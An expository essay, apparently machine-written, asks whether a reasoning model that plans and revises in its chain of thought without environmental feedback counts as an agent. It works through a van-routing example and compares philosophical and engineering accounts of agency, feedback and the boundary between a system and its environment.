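# Whether deliberation without environmental feedback counts as agency

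## How a reasoning model plans and revises without acting

In the plainest sense, an agent is something that acts. *Agents and Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook on artint.info, lists a person, a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its examples of agents. Deliberation is the thinking that can come before an action, when a thinker sets out options, works out where each would lead and chooses one. Deliberation and action are hard to separate in people and animals, because a creature that deliberates also moves about, sees what its movements do and adjusts.

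A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. In that text it can draft a plan, predict how the plan would turn out, find a fault and write a better plan, all before it has changed anything outside itself or received any feedback from its environment. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much something must do to be an agent, and a model that deliberates in this way meets some of their criteria much more clearly than others.

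### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) writes the whole procedure as a product:

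$$P(y \mid x_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_0; \theta)$$

Here $x_0$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training has set and which stay fixed during the run. Each new token therefore depends on the parameters and the transcript, which consists of the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Any difference between the model's position at step 1 and at step 500 comes from the 499 tokens in between.

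Saying that the model rereads the transcript before each token is a slight simplification, because software stores and reuses much of the earlier computation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such reuse between successive model calls in Codex, OpenAI's coding system. But the stored results are computed from the same text, so they add no new information.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before its answer. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes one common format, in which tags separate the reasoning from the final answer. Developers encourage useful reasoning with rewards during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that simple rules rewarded an early DeepSeek model for correct answers and for keeping to the format.

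A reasoning model cannot delete text it has already generated, so an early mistake stays in the transcript and can mislead the reasoning that follows. The model can revise only by writing more text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that DeepSeek-R1-Zero often marks such a revision with "wait" or "alternatively". Models can also revise without long chains of thought. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of models made corrections within the same response, sometimes openly acknowledging the error and sometimes not. These included models not tuned for long reasoning, which suggests to Silver and colleagues that the training of reasoning models amplifies an ability to self-correct that models already have.

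### The van

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model for the best order of stops on a delivery round. A van leaves its depot at 15:00 with parcels for three addresses, A, B and C. The drive takes 40 minutes from the depot to A, 50 from A to B, 70 from A to C, and 40 between B and C in either direction. For simplicity, unloading takes no time. C closes at 17:00 and B at 18:00. The road from A to C crosses a bridge that has a 10% chance of being shut today. The prompt includes no direct times from the depot to B or C, so A comes first.

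The model begins its chain of thought with the obvious order, A-B-C, and adds up the times. The van reaches A at 15:40, B at 16:30 and C at 17:10. In the next few tokens, the model compares 17:10 with the closing time and notes that the van is ten minutes late. It then tries the other order.

| Order | First stop | Second stop | Third stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | A at 15:40 | B at 16:30 | C at 17:10, ten minutes after closing |
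| A-C-B | A at 15:40 | C at 16:50 | B at 17:30 |

The second order meets both closing times, and the model gives it as the answer.

We can say that the model "noticed" the problem if we mean only what happened in the text. The prompt implied the 17:10 arrival but did not state it. Once the model had written that time beside the closing time, a revision became a much more likely continuation than it had been a few lines earlier. The 17:10 arrival is a simulated consequence, meaning a result of a possible action that the model predicts in its own text without the action taking place. If the model had made an addition error and written 16:50 for the first draft, it might well have given A-B-C as its answer, because only more of its own text could have corrected the error.

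The model can find the late arrival at C by careful arithmetic on the numbers in the prompt, but it can't determine from them whether the bridge is open. It can still work out that the van reaches C with only ten minutes to spare, so a detour that adds more than that would mean a missed delivery, and it can write a fallback for the driver. But repeating the claim that the bridge is open doesn't give the model any more evidence that it is.

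### The same van with a tool

All of this took place in a text-only run, in which the model goes from prompt to answer without using tools or receiving anything from outside. In a tool loop, by contrast, the model issues a command, outside software carries it out, and the software adds the result to the transcript before calling the model again. Bolin describes how this works in Codex. Each call to the model ends in either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as one to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs the command and appends the output to the prompt, so the old prompt becomes the beginning of the new one. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

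A reasoning model generates text one token at a time, with or without tools. In a tool loop, however, some of the transcript comes from outside the model, and its content depends on files, websites or machines that the model did not create.

An influential early design for such a loop is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, built by prompting an ordinary language model. The system goes round a cycle of thought, action and observation. Formally, at step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ in light of its context, which is the record of everything so far:

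$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Yao and colleagues then enlarge the set of available actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A step drawn from $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought". It does not change the external environment, so it produces no observation and only lengthens the context, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. It is odd to classify thoughts as actions when they lack the response from the world that actions normally bring. In these terms, a text-only run is a ReAct run in which every step before the answer is a thought.

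Experiments by Yao and colleagues give some idea of what the outside connection contributes. They gave the language model PaLM-540B questions without supporting documents. In one condition it could only reason; in another it could also search Wikipedia and look up strings within a page. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia articles, reasoning alone did slightly better, with 29.4% exact matches against 27.4%. On Fever, where the task is to check a claim, reasoning with search did better, at 60.9% against 56.3%. The scores were close, but the types of error differed. In a hand-labelled sample from HotpotQA, invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the failures with search. With search, 47% of failures were reasoning errors, against 16% for reasoning alone, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.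 The model is old and the sample small (200 runs, including successes), so the exact percentages matter less than the change in the type of mistake.

If the model planning the van's route had access to a traffic service, it could check whether the bridge was open. The reply would enter the transcript and, unlike any sentence the model wrote itself, would depend directly on the state of the bridge.

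Current frontier models usually run with tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews work up to the end of August 2026 and describes models that call tools, operate interfaces, delegate work and control laboratory equipment. It excludes ordinary chat systems that have no way to act on the outside world, and it does not estimate what share of use involves tools. A text-only run is thus a limiting case, but it is useful because it isolates the deliberation. If a system with a web browser and a command line looks like an agent, those tools may be the reason, and it is hard to tell what the reasoning adds. The text-only case also resembles part of ordinary tool use, since a model may write at length between one command and the next without receiving any new input.

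### Action, observation and feedback

Asking whether the van's planner acted or sensed requires clear definitions. The *environment* is whatever lies outside the system's chosen boundary and can affect the system or be affected by it. An *action* is, as a first approximation, something the system does that can change the environment. It helps to distinguish actions from commands, because a command may not be carried out. In an example from artint.info, a program that shops for a household may issue a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10, but the shop may have run out. Similarly, the answer "A-C-B" is at most an instruction to a driver, who may not follow it.

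An *observation* is input whose content depends on the state of the environment. The prompt is an observation, since somebody presumably looked up the driving times and closing hours in it. But the model receives the prompt only once, before writing anything, so the prompt cannot contain information about the effects of what the model writes.

*Feedback* is input that depends on the effects of the system's earlier output and can change its later output. A clear case is when the driver follows the model's route and reports that the van reached C at 17:20, and the model then replans the rest of the round. The traffic service's reply is a less clear case, because it depends on the model's query but contains no information about what happened to a van on the proposed route.

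Engineers use feedback to distinguish open from closed loops. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on control, defines feedback as an arrangement of two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. The loop is closed when this influence forms a cycle and open when the cycle is broken. A boiler on a timer runs open-loop because it heats for an hour regardless of how warm the house is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature that the heating has helped to produce, so it can compensate for an open window.

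The same distinction applies to plans. In *Planning and Control in Artificial Intelligence*, Bonet and Geffner describe an open-loop plan as a fixed sequence of actions and a closed-loop plan as one in which the next action depends on what the system observes. Their framework allows for planning without sensor feedback. The planner then tracks the probability of each state of the world and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal certain or, by a looser standard they mention, at least 90% likely. If a shut bridge delays the van by more than ten minutes, the route A-C-B only just meets the looser standard, because both deliveries arrive on time with a probability of exactly 0.9. Under a closed-loop plan, the van would check the bridge at A, then drive to C if the bridge is open and otherwise to B, so that at least the delivery to B arrives on time.

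A text-only run could produce the branching plan as easily as the fixed one. A driver following the branching plan would be in a closed loop with the road, but the model would have received no input after the prompt. Whether a plan responds to the world is therefore separate from whether the model did so while writing it.

Greedy search, one of Bonet and Geffner's search methods, picks an action based on the state its model of the world predicts. If the system can observe what really happens, it continues from the actual state when the prediction is wrong, as when a block that should have landed on another block falls on the table. The van's planner had only predicted states, so it compared a predicted arrival with a closing time but never with an actual arrival.

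Work of this kind fits what artint.info's *Agent Design Space* calls offline reasoning, the computation an agent does before it has to act. Its example is a delivery robot that plans its day in advance and then has to adapt when somebody wants coffee early. Unlike the van's planner, which stops once it has answered, the robot eventually acts.

The example leaves two questions open. The first is whether the process meets accounts of agency that require a system to act and to sense. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reserves the word "agentic" for language models that reason, act and interact, and the planner only reasons. Other accounts require less, or something else. The second question is whether the discovery of the late arrival counts as feedback. The 17:10 figure followed from the model's own draft, became part of the text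 from which the model generated its next tokens, and changed the plan. But the model wrote the figure itself, without input from any road or clock.

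## What different accounts of agency require

People define agency for different purposes. A biologist may want a definition that describes what a bacterium has that a falling stone lacks, while an engineer may only want a name for the kind of system she builds. The van's planner can therefore meet one definition and fail another. The accounts differ most over whether an agent must exchange anything with an environment.

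### Acting on an environment and sensing it

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook gives one of the most permissive definitions of an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 1995 wording, which defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. An effector is whatever a system uses to change things outside itself, such as a robot's arm.

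The van's planner easily meets this definition, since we can view receiving a prompt as perceiving and answering it as acting. It does each only once, but the definition sets no minimum, and what the system perceives need not depend on what it did earlier. A model that replied "A-B-C" with no chain of thought would also qualify. So would an electric door, although a door, unlike a person, seems to have no control over how it interacts with its surroundings. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) use the door example in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* to show how little this kind of definition requires.

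Planning does affect what kind of agent a system is. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) summarises a classification from the textbook's 2003 edition, in which the simplest agents follow fixed rules, as a thermostat does, and more sophisticated ones evaluate outcomes. A robot taxi is a goal-based agent if it compares routes until it finds one that reaches the passenger's destination in time. It is a utility-based agent if it scores the routes for time, cost and comfort and takes the best trade-off. The van's planner compares routes in much the same way, but it only names a route, while the taxi also drives it.

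Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition, which Miehling and colleagues also quote, is much stricter. An agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, and pursue its own agenda. It must also act so as to affect what it senses in the future. This last condition requires a closed loop, so it rules out a text-only run, where the prompt is the only observation. If the user wrote back to say that the van was late, the model would receive feedback, but the definition would then apply to the longer exchange rather than the original run.

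It is also doubtful that the planner has an agenda of its own, since the user wanted the parcels delivered. One could still argue that the planner is an agent by treating the transcript as its environment, so that writing "17:10" counts as acting and then reading it counts as sensing. Whether this works depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which Franklin and Graesser's definition doesn't settle.

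### The bacterium's standard

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed an account in 2009 that covers some of the simplest living things and excludes most machines. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate its three conditions, each necessary for agency and together sufficient. The first, individuality, is that a system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. The second, normativity, is that what the system needs to continue existing determines what is good or bad for it. The third, interactional asymmetry, is that the system regulates its exchange with the environment according to those norms, so that it is the source of what happens between them.

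A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the cell and its membrane. This makes some chemicals food for the bacterium and others poison, and the bacterium moves towards the food. The third condition rules out cases such as a nurse caring for a hospital patient. The care serves the patient's needs well, but the patient is not the source of it, so being cared for is not something the patient does.

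Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models and conclude that the models fail the first two and partly fail the third. On individuality, they point out that people build a model and keep it running, and that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. On normativity, they argue that the model doesn't risk falling apart if it acts badly, and that the measure of error used to train it comes from outside. In the van example, the user supplied the standard that matters, which is C's closing time. A late parcel would harm the customer but leave the model unaffected.

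Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more qualified conclusion about asymmetry. A language model starts only when somebody prompts it, and they compare what follows to something rolling down a slope. But they grant that the model takes a larger share in the interaction by using its own output, particularly when engineers add memory and tools, as if it could reshape the slope while rolling.

As evidence that models lack norms of their own, they write that a model never "realizes" a mistake unless somebody prompts it to. Silver and colleagues observed unprompted corrections, which count against this. The argument can hold without the claim, because a system may reliably catch its errors by a standard that somebody else gave it.

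More importantly, the account excludes the van's planner for reasons other than its lack of feedback. Suppose we connected the model to the traffic service and the van's location, so that it could send the driver new instructions and observe the results. It would then act, sense and adjust, but it would still not produce or sustain itself, and a late parcel would still not harm it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* concludes that artificial systems in general lack even minimal agency on this view, and it ties the account to metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros are slightly less restrictive. They allow that a self-sustaining network of habits, such as a person builds up by living in a body, can also make something an individual with norms of its own. A text-only run doesn't build up habits, since the model's parameters stay fixed.

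### Reasons and causes

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who began with human action, both held what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, on which an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. A woman who turns on a light may alert a burglar without knowing that he is there. Alerting him is still her action, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally. The encyclopedia distinguishes this conception from the standard theory, which people often confuse with it. That theory draws on Davidson's work and adds an account of what makes an event intentional. On this account, mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions must make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way.

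Anscombe and Davidson took reasons to have the form of a practical syllogism, in which one premise states a goal, another states a way to reach it, and the action follows. The van's planner produces text that looks very much like this. Its chain of thought contains a goal (both parcels should arrive before closing) and a means (the order A-C-B achieves that), and its answer follows from them. The action would have to be giving the answer, because the model cannot drive the route.

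A text can state reasons without anyone holding them, so whether the model counts as an agent under the standard theory depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. Most supporters of the theory are realists, who think it is correct to ascribe a belief to a system only if it has an internal state with the right content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as far from obvious whether artificial systems have such states. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs and desires. This condition counts against cats much more than against language models, but he did not claim that using language is enough to have beliefs.

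Even if the planner has beliefs and desires, they must cause the answer in the right way. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused what he desired, but he did not act. Suppose, in the van case, the model switches to A-C-B because, in the text it learned from, a complaint about the first of two options usually comes before a recommendation of the second. The line about 17:10 would then cause the right answer, but not because it reports lateness. One could test for this by adding an irrelevant complaint to the draft, such as one about the van's colour, and seeing whether the model switches anyway.

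The standard theory requires neither feedback nor sensing during deliberation. But it requires a capacity for intentional action, and philosophers disagree about whether purely mental events such as deciding can be actions. The theory may also be the wrong one for simple cases. Pacherie, a philosopher of action, observes that starting from intentional agency makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency and allowing that a bacterium may have another.

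### Predicting what the system will do

Daniel Dennett holds that it is right to describe a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and that a system is an agent under the same condition. We can apply this test without settling the question about internal states.

To apply this test to the planner, suppose we describe it as wanting both parcels to arrive before closing time. If we change the prompt so that C closes at 17:30, we would predict from this description that the model will keep its first draft, since A-B-C reaches C at 17:10 and avoids the bridge. If the model does so, and does similar things across many other changes, the description is useful and the planner passes. The test doesn't require the van to move or the model to learn what happened to it.

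In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts Dennett's approach for the simplest kind of goal. A system has a goal in this sense if it aims for some state in many different situations and maintains that state when something disturbs it. Dung argues that a pocket calculator fails this test. Describing it as wanting to get sums right adds nothing, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintains. Dung accepts that large language models pass, since attributing to them the goal of accurate text prediction is the best way to predict what they do.

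Like a calculator, the van's planner takes in figures and puts out an answer, but the two can differ in how they handle errors. A calculator carries a mistyped figure through to its answer, while a language model can sometimes correct an error partway through, as in the experiments by Silver and colleagues. The model does this within the text, without outside help. This is a modest form of maintaining a goal against disturbance. It supports describing the model in terms of goals, though it doesn't show whether the goal is to deliver parcels or to write the sort of text that usually follows.

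Barandiaran and Almendros think standards like this let in too much. They concede that language models easily count as agents on a related view, representational functionalism, which identifies the mind with drawing inferences from representations of the world. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has made such an inference, and a language model can make it too. But they object that an output is not automatically an action. They hold that inference alone does not account for the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown towards it by the wind.

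### Modelling what would happen

A third group of accounts seems more likely to count a system that only deliberates as an agent. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, identifies agency with one essential property, an agent's ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A counterfactual model represents what would happen if the agent took an action, whether or not it does. Davoody Beni intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents.

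The van's planner chooses between routes by simulating the consequences of driving them, such as the late arrival at C. This almost fits the account, which requires a system to model the outcomes of its own actions, but driving is the action of the van or the driver. The planner can only write "A-B-C" or "A-C-B". To model the outcomes of those actions, it would have to represent what follows from giving each answer, for instance that the driver will probably follow it.

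The definition assumes that the actions an agent models are its own, but does not require the agent to carry them out. A system with no actions would therefore have nothing of the right kind to model. This makes the van's planner a borderline case. If we assume that the driver always follows its answer, answering "A-B-C" has the same outcome as driving A-B-C, so a model of one serves as a model of the other. This would not hold for a planner that worked out the best move for a general who died centuries ago, because its answer could not lead to the move being made.

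How well the planner models outcomes is also open to dispute. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling and colleagues rank such models on Judea Pearl's three-level scale. The lowest level, association, covers correlations, the next covers the effects of intervening, and the highest covers what would have happened if one had acted differently. They place language models at the lowest level and people at the highest. However, they give all language models a single rating and do not test whether a long chain of thought raises it. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) say that language models can support "what if" questions, but that their counterfactual reasoning is still relatively shallow.

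Miehling and colleagues also propose their own definition, "functional agency", with three conditions. The system must generate actions towards an objective using information from the environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The idea comes from earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that would behave differently if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. If we tell the van's planner that the drive from B to C now takes 20 minutes instead of 40, then A-B-C reaches C at 16:50, with no bridge to cross, and a competent model will change its answer. The model can meet the third condition without feedback, because the condition concerns how it would respond to new information, which the prompt can supply. A thermostat cannot meet it, since its rule stays fixed whatever its heating does to the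 room. Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree and place language models some way below people.

### The requirement to perform

Adlam and colleagues say explicitly that modelling is not enough. They want to know whether a purely quantum system could be an agent, and they assume three necessary conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, including its own place in it. It must be able to use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions. And it must be able to perform reliably the action with the highest expected utility, which they write as

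$$E_i = \sum_j p_j^i U_j^i$$

Here $p_j^i$ is the probability that action $i$ leads to outcome $j$, and $U_j^i$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose the van's planner gives one point for each parcel that reaches B or C on time, and assumes the worst about the bridge, so that a closure makes both late. The order A-B-C never uses the bridge and always gets one of the two parcels there on time, so its expected utility is 1. For the other order,

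$$E_{\text{A-C-B}} = 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$$

The planner can do this sum in its chain of thought, and the prompt gives it enough information to build a rough model of the roads. But the prompt includes nothing about the planner's own place in that world, so the first condition is only partly met. The third condition is the main obstacle. Adlam and colleagues describe an agent as having a limited set of actions "available to it", from which it must choose. Driving the van isn't one of the planner's available actions, so if the alternatives are routes, the planner can identify the best one but can't drive it.

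Their physics contains a close parallel. Quantum theory does not allow perfect copying of an unknown state, so a purely quantum system cannot copy its model of the world to try out different actions on it. Adlam and colleagues then suppose the environment supplies as many identical copies as the system likes. The system can now apply one operation to the first copy and a different one to the second, and the results contain the information about which worked better. It meets the first two conditions. But they prove that no quantum operation can then reliably apply the better choice to a third copy, and they conclude that the system is still not an agent, because it cannot act on the result of modelling its options.

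Adlam and colleagues' condition requires only the ability to perform the best action, and they accept that real agents sometimes fail to. They present their account as one useful concept among several, which they chose because it describes everyday human deliberation. If the alternatives are the answers "A-B-C" and "A-C-B", the planner can give the better one. But we would then have to say that it compared the effects of the two answers, which again assumes that the driver will obey.

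### Degrees and thresholds

Some philosophers think the question shouldn't get a plain yes or no. Dung, for example, proposes five dimensions of agency, and the van's planner rates very differently across them.

The planner has goals in the minimal sense set by Dennett's test. It may also reach Dung's higher level of goal-directedness, which is for systems that represent the value of outcomes separately from how actions lead to them, and choose by combining the two. In its text, the planner keeps closing times separate from driving times and then compares them. For planning, Dung looks for decisions that depend on one another over time and a learned grasp that some things are worth doing only for what they lead to. Choosing the second stop with the third in mind is a small case of this. Intentionality, in Dung's sense, requires beliefs and an ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise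 or endorse them, so whether the planner has it is as uncertain as it was on the standard theory.

On the other two dimensions, autonomy and efficacy, language models without added tools fall below the minimum. They start only when somebody prompts them, and they affect the world only through a person who acts on what they write, such as the van's driver. Neither failure is decisive for Dung, because he holds that only minimal goal-directedness is necessary for being an agent. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, remain agents although they lack efficacy. On his account, the planner is therefore an agent despite falling short on autonomy and efficacy.

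Chai and Railton list seven capacities, which also come in degrees. The planner arguably has the first three: representing its situation, having goals, and attaching expected values to the options. The fourth is selecting and initiating behaviour, and the fifth is forming plans and carrying them out. The planner selects the behaviour and forms the plans, but the driver initiates the behaviour and carries out the plans. The planner lacks most of the seventh, autonomy, since the user sets the task and starts the run.

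The sixth capacity, learning, bears most directly on feedback. Chai and Railton define it as noticing whether a situation or the outcome of a behaviour matches what one expected, and revising one's expectations if it doesn't. The van's planner finds a mismatch between an expectation and a requirement, but learning in Chai and Railton's sense needs an observed outcome.

They do not state how much of each capacity a system needs. They remark that programs that recognise digits or predict the shapes of proteins are not typically considered agents, because such programs only predict and categorise. But they are willing to call a sponge larva an agent, although it cannot plan, because it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle. The van's planner has nearly the opposite profile to the larva. To say which of the two has more agency, one would have to decide how much planning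 counts relative to movement, and a profile does not include those weights.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a stricter definition of "agent". To qualify, a system must have an active and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning and executing several steps, and maintain a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet these three minimum requirements can still vary along several dimensions. Simple chatbots do not qualify, and language models with tools are an edge case because whether they qualify depends on how engineers set them up.

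The van's planner fails the first requirement and partly fails the others, since it plans without executing and keeps nothing after the run. Treating the space of possible routes as its environment would not make it an agent. Bent allows abstract environments, such as the space of mathematical theorems, but requires an agent to alter its environment in a way that lasts and that others can observe. The van has the same possible routes after the run as before.

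The shared minimum Bent proposes would help researchers compare results and lawmakers know what they are regulating. At present, one conference paper may use "agent" for a group of language models that discuss medical decisions, and another for a simulated body learning to play hide and seek. But the proposal does not settle the philosophical question. Bent acknowledges this, and coins the word "agenticness" to avoid any claim about agency in the deeper sense. Bent and Dung can therefore agree on every fact about the van's planner and still disagree about the word "agent".

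Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold for a different reason. Symons and Abumusab argue that it is more fruitful to study agency in dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that calling something an agent changes how we treat it. A person whose cat likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there, and we trust other people in ways that we do not trust machines, which we merely rely on. On their account, an agent's accessible history, the range of things it can do, and its environment always influence its actions and goals, and its actions in turn change all three. They conclude that language models do not yet meet this standard. The planner clearly fails it, because the next delivery round begins with no trace of this one.

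The table gives the result of each account for a text-only run. "Sensing" includes receiving the prompt.

| Account | Acting required | Sensing required | Provisional result for the van's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | Yes, but once is enough | Yes, but once is enough | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, over time | Yes, and its acts must affect what it senses later | Not an agent |
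| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | Yes, as the source of the exchange | Yes, as part of regulating the exchange | Not an agent, with or without feedback |
| Standard theory | A capacity for intentional action | No separate condition | Depends on whether it has beliefs and desires that cause its answer in the right way |
| Dennett | Only behaviour to predict | No | Agent, if describing it by its goals predicts it well |
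| Davoody Beni | No, but the modelled actions must be its own | No separate condition | Borderline |
| Miehling and colleagues | Yes, towards an objective | Yes, information from the environment | Agent to a limited degree |
| Adlam and colleagues | Yes, an ability to perform the best action | Yes, to build a model of the world | Fails if the actions are routes, may pass if they are answers |
| Dung | Not for minimal agency | Not for minimal agency | Agent without autonomy or efficacy |
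| Chai and Railton | By degrees | By degrees, including observed outcomes | Partial profile, with no learning from outcomes |
| Bent | Yes, with lasting and measurable effects | Yes, to keep its picture of the environment up to date | Not an agent |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Yes, and its acts must shape its later options | Yes, over its history | Not an agent |

### Choosing an account to fit the verdict

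There are so many accounts of agency that people can find one to support the answer they already had. They can cite Davoody Beni if the chain of thought impresses them and Barandiaran if it doesn't. They may report the account correctly even if they chose it for its conclusion. That mistake shows only when they apply the same account to a case where they have no stake in the answer.

A system that books flights, pays for them and rebooks when the airline cancels both acts and receives feedback. On Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account, neither it nor the van's planner is an agent, because neither sustains itself. Anyone who wants to count the booking system as an agent but not the planner therefore needs some other reason for excluding the planner. Similarly, anyone who relies on Russell and Norvig to count the planner as an agent has to count the electric door as one too.

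It is reasonable to choose an account of agency to suit a purpose, as long as the purpose is settled first. A regulator who wants to know which systems can do damage without a person stepping in has good reason to look at efficacy, and by that measure the planner is of little concern. But efficacy does not measure whether the planner has goals or can reason about consequences, so the regulator cannot conclude from this that it lacks either.

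A subtler mistake is to combine conditions from two accounts as if they came from one. This can make it seem that the van's planner meets Adlam and colleagues' standard, which requires an agent to model its options and perform the best one. The planner modelled two routes and found that A-C-B was better. Its answer counts as an action on Russell and Norvig's definition, because it is an output through an effector, so the planner appears to have performed the best option. But the option it modelled was driving a route, and the action it took was sending a message. If the options are routes, the planner did not perform any of them. If they are messages, the argument needs evidence that the planner compared what each message would lead to, and adding up driving times is not enough by itself.

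Conditions from different accounts can also be combined to deny agency. Someone may argue that the planner isn't an agent because, unlike a bacterium, it doesn't sustain itself. If a critic then describes a robot that repairs itself and finds its own power, the first person may add that a real agent must also be able to reflect on its reasons. A bacterium can't do that, so the two conditions together exclude the creature that motivated the first one. Neither Barandiaran nor Davidson proposed combining them.

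Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook is cited for two different sets of conditions for agency. Miehling and colleagues take from it the short definition about sensors and effectors. Bent attributes to it a longer list, which requires an agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a prolonged period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The van's planner meets the short definition but fails at least the persistence condition on Bent's list, so it is safer to state the conditions than to say that something is an agent "in Russell and Norvig's sense".

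An account of agency can legitimately combine ideas from several others, as long as it is applied consistently to every system. Dung's goal-directedness draws substantially on Dennett, and the intentionality dimension comes from the tradition of Anscombe and Davidson. But Dung sets out the five dimensions before judging any system, then applies the same five to bacteria, cats, chess programs and language models.

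## Where the system ends and its environment begins

Even under a single account of agency, whether the van's planner counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. Franklin and Graesser, for example, require an agent's actions to affect what it senses later. The planner reads its own transcript, so whether it meets this condition depends on whether the transcript is part of the planner or part of its environment.

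The narrowest boundary people use contains only the network, the trained model that turns a transcript into probabilities for the next token. A wider one contains the whole run from prompt to answer but excludes the user. The widest also includes the user who carries out the plan, for example by driving a van.

### The network and its transcript

Researchers often use the narrowest boundary when they train language models by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour according to rewards. They describe writing as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. *From r to Q* (2024) sets out a version for single tokens, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses essentially the same one:

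$$s_t = (x_0, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t \mid a_t$$

The state $s_t$ is the transcript so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The bar stands for joining two pieces of text, so the new state is the old transcript with that token added. The process ends when the action is an end-of-text token.

Suppose the planner's transcript currently ends with "B at 16:30 and C at". If the next token is "17", the new state is the same text with "17" added. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) explicitly treats this step as a change in the environment. On this description, the network acts hundreds of times in a run and each action changes what it reads next, as Franklin and Graesser's condition requires.

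Barandiaran and Almendros call this return of the model's own text "externalized" feedback. They compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself.

The transcript is an unusually predictable environment, since the new state is always the old text plus the chosen token. After the prompt, the network determines everything except the random draw. It may give "Wait" a probability of 60% and "So" a probability of 40%, and the software then picks one at random for the network to read next. But the draw carries no information about the bridge, because the odds of "Wait" are the same whether the bridge is open or shut.

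The draw of a token can be assigned to either the network or its environment. The formula above treats the drawn token as the network's action. We could instead say that the network's action is to give the probabilities and that the environment picks the token. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that there may not even be any randomness. Computers usually get their random numbers from a routine whose output follows from its internal state. If we include that state in the description, the whole process becomes deterministic.

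### The run as a single action

Leonard's notes serve as his memory, which is a reason to count them as part of him. If we treat the transcript the same way, writing "17:10" and reading it back both happen inside the planner. The planner then makes one observation, the prompt, and takes one action, the answer, with no exchange with its environment in between.

Reinforcement learning also has a formal description of this boundary, in which the prompt is the state, the full response is the action, and the process ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) presents it alongside the token-level description and reports that researchers widely consider both. A response of five hundred tokens therefore counts as five hundred actions under the token-level description and as one action under this one.

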